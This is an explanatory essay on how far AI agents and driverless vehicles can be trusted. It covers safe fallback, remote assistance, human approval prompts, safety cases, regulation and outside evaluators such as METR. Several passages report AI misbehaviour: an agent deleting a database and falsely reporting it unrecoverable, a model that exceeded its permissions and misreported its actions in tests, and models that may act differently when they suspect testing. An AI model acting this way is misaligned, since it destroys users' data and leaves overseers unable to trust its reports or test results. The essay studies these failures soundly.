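Underreporting probably doesn't hide a high rate of conspicuous failures, such as deleted databases. Suppose agents run 100 million programming sessions in a year and the press reports ten deleted databases, or one per ten million sessions. If another 100 deletions went unreported, the rate would still be only about one in a million. For agents to delete a database in 1% of sessions, there would have to be about 100,000 unreported deletions for every reported one. That is very unlikely, because companies notice when their data disappear and enough of them complain in public.

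People affected by quiet failures often don't know about them. A traveller who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a fare rule may pay more without realising it. METR's programmers lost time with AI but reported that they had saved it, so they would have made few complaints. When almost nobody notices a type of failure, there will be few reports of it whether the failure is rare or common. Counting successes doesn't help either, because users would count many of these failures as successes.

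A company can estimate how many mistakes it is missing by checking a random sample of finished work. The shop in the earlier example knew of 20 wrong payments out of 4,000, mostly from complaints, and customers who receive too much seldom complain. If it checks 500 payments at random and finds ten mistakes, the best estimate is 80 wrong payments in the month, four times the number it knew about. Because the sample contains only ten mistakes, the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 150, but even 40 is twice the known total. At two minutes each, checking 500 payments would take one person about 17 hours.

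## Safe failure and human supervision

A shop that checks a sample of its agent's completed payments finds mistakes only after the money has gone. It is better to catch them beforehand, and a system that does this well can deserve trust even though it sometimes fails. Suppose a refund agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, and spending limits and human checks stop 95% of those mistakes. Customers then see one wrong payment in 4,000, although the agent is no more accurate.

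### How a driverless car gives up

A car's fallback is what it does when it can no longer drive normally. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it has to detect the problem itself, whether that is a blocked sensor, a collision or weather it wasn't designed to handle. It then chooses a manoeuvre it can still carry out and comes to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition.

A car that stops as soon as a fault occurs may be left standing in fast traffic, but driving on to a shoulder means relying for longer on equipment that may be failing. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck that gets no reply to a request for help would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that a car without a link to company staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to stop.

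Fallback fails if the software doesn't detect the problem, so engineers often add a simple monitor that is separate from the main software. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why such a monitor can be valuable. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

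The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group got similar results on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle.

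Uber's own software was a poor replacement for Volvo's braking. To avoid braking for false alarms, it braked in an emergency only if it could prevent a collision altogether, and otherwise relied on the person in the driver's seat to respond. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

### Advice and remote control

Many driverless cars request help from a person before they abandon a trip. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that someone elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The software still drives, unlike in remote driving, where the distant person controls the vehicle. Markey asked seven companies about these arrangements in February 2026, and five described them.

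| Company | What its remote workers can do | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a choice | Michigan |
| Zoox | Advise, including by suggesting a path | United States |
| Waymo | Advise, and in rare cases move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas and California |

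Waymo said it had never used the 2 mph tool outside training.

The distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it matters because of delay. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the Philippines, and 150 milliseconds between the car and an American center. At 30 mph, the car travels 11 feet in the first case and 6.6 feet in the second, which a remote driver would have to allow for. An adviser's full reply takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, and in five seconds the car would travel 220 feet. Remote assistance therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't intend it to.

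The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticizes Waymo for the longer communication delay with its overseas workers. Delay is a fair objection to remote driving, which research suggests can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, but it matters much less when a worker is helping a stopped car with a road closure. Distance probably didn't cause the best-known mistake, since the remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan.

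Staffing is a more serious concern. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. If a request takes 30 seconds to handle, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. That may be enough on a normal day but not when the whole fleet needs help at once, as in San Francisco's 2025 power cut.

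Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo usually is to that limit, because all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility said such figures aren't comparable between companies. Both points may be true, but a regulator could define a common measure and collect it in confidence. Federal crash data don't provide this information either. Teoh and colleagues found that the data use one code for both remote driving and remote assistance.

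The engineer Philip Koopman argues that we should judge whether the car and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, also calls the helpers remote drivers. That term blurs the useful distinction between helping a car and driving it, but Koopman is right to assess the two together. Waymo's crash record already includes the effect of its remote workers, so it is weak evidence of how safely the same cars would drive with half as many.

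### When pulling over does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

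Pulling over is sensible after most collisions because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone may be under or beside the car. A car should therefore check that nobody is there before it moves again, and stay where it is if it can't tell. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

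Cruise then made things worse by leaving the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

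A human driver caused the first collision, so a full account might have harmed Cruise much less. Candour is part of trustworthiness because outsiders see few crashes themselves. Once a company leaves the worst fact out of a report, nobody can trust its good figures without checking them. The same applies to an agent's account of its own work, such as the Replit agent's false report that nobody could restore the database it had deleted.

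### Safeguards for agents

Most of a car's safeguards have a counterpart in software.

| Vehicle | Agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on where it may drive | Permission to use only certain tools and data |
| Separate emergency braking | Ordinary software that blocks forbidden actions |
| Minimal risk condition | Stopping with no task left half done |
| Remote assistance | Asking the user before an irreversible step |
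| None | Undo |

Nobody can undo a collision, but a company can make many of an AI agent's actions reversible by delaying their final effect. It can keep deleted files for 30 days, for example, or hold each outgoing payment for an hour. The delay helps only if somebody would notice the mistake in that time, so a one-hour hold does little for a customer who reads bank statements once a month.

An agent that spends money needs both a cap on each transaction and a cap on the total. If an agent can pay out at most $100 per refund but handles 10,000 requests a month, a repeated fault could still cost $1 million. A shop that normally refunds $6,000 a day could add a daily cap of $9,000, which would stop a malfunctioning agent within a day and rarely interrupt normal refunds.

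Stopping can also do harm online. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight. It cancels the old booking, finds that the new fare has gone up, and stops to ask. The traveller now has no flight. If the agent reserves the new seat before it cancels the old one, it can stop at any point without stranding the traveller. Developers therefore have to plan the order of the steps around where the agent might stop.

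An agent can also decline a task or pass it to a person when its confidence is low. This works only if its confidence is lower on the tasks it gets wrong, which good calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Companies often answer worries about an AI system by pointing out that a person supervises it. Supervision makes the system safe only if the person notices the problem, understands it, has time to respond and has the authority to do so. Uber's operator in Tempe had the authority to intervene and would have had time if she had been watching the road.

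The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

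The test driver had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the loss of attention that comes with a dependable machine, and have found it in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. People detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at catching failures. The NTSB also found inattention and overreliance behind crashes of Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, so the problem isn't confined to test drivers.

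The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the word "complacency" wrongly blames the operator's state of mind, because losing vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips. "Inevitable" goes too far, since the operator broke a company rule by streaming a show. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and could not reasonably expect all of them to stay alert for hours. It recorded them on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

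Five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If two operators each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both look away at the same time only a ninth of the time. In practice, they may distract each other, but they may also remind each other to watch. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and added a new camera system that alerts the operator in the car and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

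A person who is paying attention can still misunderstand. The remote worker in Michigan had only one question to answer about the school bus and got it wrong. An agent's user can make the same kind of mistake when the agent asks for permission to run a command they don't understand. A prompt with the text "This will permanently delete 1,214 customer records" gives them a much better chance of deciding correctly.

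It is easier to give a supervisor time to respond to an agent than to a car, since an agent can usually wait for hours without harm. Deciding how much authority the supervisor should have is harder. A supervisor needs the power to stop the system, but too much power to overrule its caution is also dangerous. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on advice that conflicts with reality, and other companies gave similar assurances, yet the Waymo car in Austin acted on the wrong answer. Under a safer rule, a person's "stop" would take effect at once, but a "go" would be accepted only if it fit what the sensors showed. The drawback is that a car that has misread a parked bus might wait until someone comes to fetch it.

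Approval prompts also depend on the user's attention. After approving 50 sensible requests, a user may approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to have switched from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent whose edits they can reverse, but it's a bad way to supervise payments, which are harder to reverse.

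A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve by habit, because most requests may deserve approval. A company could check whether they do by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful user should refuse, and counting how many people approve it.

### When asking is worth the interruption

Asking a person is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of asking:

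p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user catches the mistake, L is the loss from an uncaught mistake, and c is the cost of the user's time. If 2% of actions are wrong, a careful user catches 90% of mistakes, and each check costs $1, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about $56.

Suppose the agent takes 100 actions a day. A mistake would cost $5 in 90 of them and $500 in the other ten. A user who approves by habit spends 10 cents' worth of time on each request but catches 20% of the mistakes.

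| Policy | Cost of asking | Expected loss from mistakes | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $109 | $109 |
| Ask about everything, and the user checks carefully | $100 | $11 | $111 |
| Ask about everything, and the user approves by habit | $10 | $87 | $97 |
| Ask only about the ten large actions, and the user checks carefully | $10 | $19 | $29 |

Checking everything carefully costs slightly more than checking nothing, and people can seldom keep it up. Approving requests out of habit costs $10 and is little better than never being asked, while ten careful checks cost the same and prevent most of the loss. More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe if they lead its user to stop reading them.

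Good confidence estimates would improve the policy further. If the agent can tell that an action has a 20% chance of being wrong, it should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about $5.60. But the formula averages losses, so a person who couldn't recover from losing a house deposit should insist on a check even when p is tiny. It also counts only what the user would pay for, while a false accusation sent to the police mostly hurts someone else.

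### Removing supervision in stages

A company can start with a person checking every case and reduce the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions under three stages of physician review. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the AI chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It can't prescribe pills, and it refers patients to a doctor when its confidence is low.

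A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes this check as weekly, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10%.

The success-run formula gives the highest reliability that these stages could demonstrate if no failures occurred. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI for prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce allows some disagreement between the AI and its reviewers in this pilot, but they must agree in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

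| Cases checked | Disagreements | Highest disagreement rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla's first 100 | 0 | 3% |
| Nolla's first 500 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Legion's first 250 | 4, the most allowed | 3.6% |
| Legion's next 1,000 | 9, the most allowed | 1.6% |

Nolla is unlikely to have a perfect record. The company says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance of no disagreements in the first 100 cases would be under 2%. What the disagreements are about matters more than whether any occur, because two doctors might choose different creams for the same face and both be right. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly expects companies to compare the AI's disagreement rate with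 the rate at which human reviewers disagree with each other.

A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also approve it out of habit, as people may with any approval prompt. If reviewers miss half the mistakes, 500 cases with no reported mistakes show only that fewer than 1.2% of the AI's choices are wrong. Reviewers who choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would give stronger evidence, but this would take more of their time.

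Even 500 careful reviews reveal little about rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 has a serious reaction that the AI should have foreseen, the chance of seeing one among the first 500 patients is only 5%. This is tolerable for acne creams because their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*), and patients have weekly check-ins (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

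The last stage has to catch new faults as well as old ones. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 1% of them wrong. A 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten bad prescriptions that month. Checking weekly could reveal the fault weeks sooner, though it wouldn't raise that chance. A cautious state would also temporarily bring back full review after each major update.

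The other two pilots Utah announced in October, one for refills and one for physical therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Nolla hopes to extend its AI to a much wider range of medical decisions. An error rate of 0.6% that leaves a few acne patients with dry skin would be far too high for a drug with dangerous interactions, so regulators should give very little weight to 500 good acne prescriptions when deciding whether the AI may prescribe such a drug.

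## The safety case and who checks it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A regulator deciding whether an AI may prescribe a dangerous drug might want it to include tests on difficult patients, an inspection of the software that checks for drug interactions, and a plan for spotting harm early, since each covers a different part of the risk. The method spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988 and a public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case.

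### How a safety case fits together

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi stops for school buses". The evidence might be 2,000 simulated encounters in which it stopped every time. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, it would be that the simulated buses cover the angles, weather and signals the taxi will meet, and that the tested software is the version that will drive. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because good test results look convincing even if nobody has explained why they apply.

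Suppose a company with 50 million driverless miles in one city wants to enter another. Its main claim is that, within the mapped area and in any weather except snow, its taxis will injure fewer people per mile than careful human drivers would. It breaks this into six smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Where the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The written domain covers what the city will present | 80,000 miles with test drivers | The test drivers came in summer and met no school buses |
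| The car drives safely in those situations | Simulations and track tests | The simulator is easier than the road, or nobody thought of a dangerous combination |
| The record from the first city applies here | 50 million driverless miles | The streets differ, or an update has changed how the car drives |
| The car stops safely when it can't go on | Tests with failed sensors, and an inspected backup monitor | The car doesn't detect the fault, or stops on a railway crossing |
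| Remote workers answer in time | Waiting times on ordinary days | A power cut makes every car ask at once |
| The company will catch new faults early | A system for reviewing near misses and traffic violations | A fault that causes no collision goes unnoticed |

If the main claim depends on all six supporting claims, doubts about them add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each one is only about 74% sure of all six if they are independent, and could be as little as 70% sure if they are not. An argument that depends on many claims therefore needs very strong support for each one.

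Two kinds of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt, but by less than it seems if they share a weakness. Suppose simulations and track tests each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. But if engineers chose both sets of tests from the same list of situations, and there is a 5% chance that the list omits the situation that would reveal the fault, the chance that both miss it is at least 5%.

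Writing the argument down also shows where a restriction could replace missing evidence. If ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, and every car asks for help once every ten minutes during a blackout, the workers can support at most 100 cars. A company that can't show how it would support 300 cars could start with fewer than 100.

### What the standards require

Four standards cover most of this ground for road vehicles.

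| Standard | Source of danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition 2018) | An electrical or electronic system malfunctions | A chip in the brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Nothing has broken, but the design isn't good enough, or people misuse it in a foreseeable way | Low sun blinds a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A machine-learning component makes errors | The training data contain almost no overturned trailers |
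| UL 4600 (third edition 2023) | Anything that could make the whole autonomous system unsafe, including maintenance and remote staff | Nobody has explained why old test results apply to a new city |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. In a driverless taxi, they can't count on anyone on board to take control. For the most demanding class of hazard, random hardware failures should happen less than once in 100 million hours, which is about 25 times rarer than fatal crashes among human drivers, assuming an average speed of 25 mph. The standard sets no such limit for design mistakes in software and relies on a careful development process instead.

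Waymo's school-bus problem falls under ISO 21448, because every part worked as built. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers redesign the system to handle known hazards and use more varied tests to look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both earlier standards to machine learning. For example, the developer has to specify what the training data must contain and argue that the errors left after training are tolerable.

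UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, makes the safety case the main requirement. It lists many topics the case must address but doesn't prescribe tests or set a pass mark. None of the four standards sets an acceptable injury rate, so a company that follows them all still has to decide, or let a regulator decide, how safe its system must be.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo's stated standard for release is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes separate checks on the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations, followed by a readiness review. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars still meet the criteria used to approve them.

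*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of the driving checks. Waymo runs each candidate version of the system through simulated emergencies chosen for the area where it will drive, then compares its collisions and serious injuries with those of a model human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver would be. Before entering a new domain, Waymo also records how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new.

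However, the test covers only emergencies that other road users cause. A car that drives past a stopped school bus creates the danger itself, so another check has to catch it. Waymo's 2025 approval guidelines list twelve criteria, including obeying traffic rules and not impeding traffic. The release that caused cars to drive past stopped school buses came out that August, three months after the guidelines. The criteria were sensible, but the tests used to check them missed the fault. Outsiders can't tell how narrowly a release passes, because Waymo doesn't publish the results for each one.

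### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them look for confirmation that the system is safe. Someone whose job is to argue for safety will notice the evidence for it and explain away the evidence against it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The loss of Nimrod XV230 illustrates the objection. In 2006 the British military aircraft, which had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They left 40% of the hazards they listed "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

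A common reply is to have independent assessors check the case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off work it should have rejected. An assessor needs enough time and expertise to find the flaws, and has to be able to refuse to sign off without losing the next contract.

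Another reply is to write the doubts, which engineers call defeaters, into the case. Each can start with "unless". For example, the taxi will stay stopped for a school bus unless another rule forces it to clear the way. The author then has to find evidence against that possibility or admit it remains open. This changes what the author looks for, but it helps only with doubts that somebody thinks of.

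Indicators tracked after release can reveal the others. UL 4600 requires developers to link measurements to the claims in the case, so that a bad reading shows which claim is wrong. Suppose a company claims that its taxis wrongly pass a school bus at most once in 100,000 encounters, and its fleet has 5,000 encounters a week. If its taxis wrongly pass two school buses in the first week, the claim is almost certainly false, because a fleet that met it would have a week that bad only about once in 800 weeks. The company can then act before anyone gets hurt. This is the strongest of the three replies, provided somebody detects the violations.

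### Approval by governments

Governments differ in whether anyone outside the company has to accept its case before the cars drive.

| | Who decides before use | What the product must meet | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Britain | The government | At least the safety of careful and competent drivers | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
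| United States | The manufacturer, plus some states | Federal vehicle standards | In force, with bills pending |
| EU AI Act | The provider, for most high-risk uses | Duties on data, records, oversight and accuracy | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

A UN forum adopted its rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other version, a technical regulation, is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country that votes for this version must consider adopting it into its own law but doesn't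 have to do so.

Approvals under Regulation 185 are unlikely before early 2027, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months to object after formal notice. Autonomous Vehicle International, however, reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

Both versions require a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and monitoring after release. Manufacturers also have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict tests with a pass mark. This makes sense for a car that will meet situations no test list contains, but it means approval depends on whether the authority's engineers can find the weak step in an argument that the manufacturer knows far better. Countries generally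 accept each other's approvals under the treaty, so one lenient authority could let a weak case through for many of them. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the clearest safety standard. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, which matters because companies sometimes report crashes incompletely, as Cruise did in the United States.

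The British standard is hard to measure because nobody knows how often careful drivers crash. An assessor could use a model of a driver, as Waymo does, but would have to decide how the modelled driver should behave before an emergency. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, the verdict would depend on how fast the modelled driver approached the school.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves them before sale. Those standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection but not how well software drives. The regulator, NHTSA, relies on crash reports, which have gaps, and on its power to investigate and order recalls. States such as California also require their own permits. The SELF DRIVE Act, one of the bills before Congress in 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the limit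 on vehicles that lack federally required features, such as a steering wheel, from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer.

The EU's AI Act matters more for agents than for cars, because it leaves most vehicle rules to separate type-approval law. The Act classes uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit as high-risk. A company that supplies an agent for such work will have to manage risks, check its data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and show that the agent is accurate and secure. For most of these uses, the company will assess its own compliance. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that books flights isn't high-risk under the Act, although it can lose a user all the money in their bank account.

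Approval before launch probably wouldn't have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault, because an update introduced it when the service was already running. To catch it, an authority would have had to check that update or monitor the right indicator.

### An AI company says no to itself

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it that September, although no authority had to approve the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had called it state of the art at computer use and software engineering, so the decision probably cost OpenAI money. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model hadn't accurately disclosed its actions in some tests and that it tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

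This is good evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a release, but weaker evidence about the models that pass. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which press reports didn't identify. OpenAI chose the tests and set the standard for passing, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had to meet the same standard.

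Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer trains and tests five unsafe versions, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. A developer should therefore report how many versions it tested, and include some tests that it didn't use to fix the rejected versions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, has eight claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Another claim is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some kinds of misalignment existed.

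Anthropic also lists doubts, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If models behave better when they suspect a test, both the good experience with earlier models and the good results for current ones could be misleading. Similarly, a gap in one list of situations can undermine both simulations and track tests.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic has asked METR to review its reports since 2025. That year, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared alongside one internal and one outside review. METR has not always agreed with Anthropic, and in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

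In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

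METR's agreement depends on the model's limited capabilities. Similarly, a delivery robot that can't exceed 3 mph is unlikely to kill anyone, however badly it steers, but only until the company fits a faster motor. Developers release more capable models every few weeks, and once limited capabilities no longer ensure safety, Anthropic would need to rely on the parts of its case that METR found weakest.

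METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the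 evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

### Who audits the auditors' independence?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with the evaluator METR in October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

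Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close socially to the people it reviews, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties and its shared office building. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

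Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check goes too far, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. An evaluator without power over a release can still tell the public when a company's argument is weak, though only while the company gives it access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a taxi passed more than one school bus in 100,000, but would find it much harder to check whether a risk is "low". Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators produce new evidence first and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists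 can judge both the company and the investigators.

The White House accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, raises the same problem. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of independent board members. The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

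Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose who checks it and how. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that the accord creates no legal requirement, although President Trump called it morally binding.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers security, interoperability between agents, and methods for establishing an agent's identity and permissions. A shop could use such standards to check that an agent asking for a refund acts for the customer. The standards wouldn't show that the agent picks the right order to refund, so its developer would still need separate evidence that it does its job well.

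### What agents can borrow from vehicles

A narrow agent can have a safety case much like a driverless taxi's. Suppose a shop claims that its refund agent will never pay out more than $9,000 a day and will send fewer than one in 1,000 payments to the wrong person. An engineer can inspect the spending cap, which is ordinary software. The shop can support the second claim by running about 3,000 test refunds without a mistake, then checking a random sample of real payments every week. The approval can expire whenever the supplier replaces the model. These steps all follow vehicle practice, and some are easier for the shop than for a carmaker because the shop can copy its database for tests and limit what one mistake costs.

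A safety case for a general assistant is much harder to make. Its developer can't list the situations it will meet or compare its record with a human rate for the same work. Waymo can make that comparison using injuries per million miles. The developer can still limit the assistant's payments and deletions, but those limits support only claims about those actions. A claim that the assistant gives sound advice on any subject has no comparable support.

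An agent's safety case also needs to claim that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Engineers can take this for granted with brakes.

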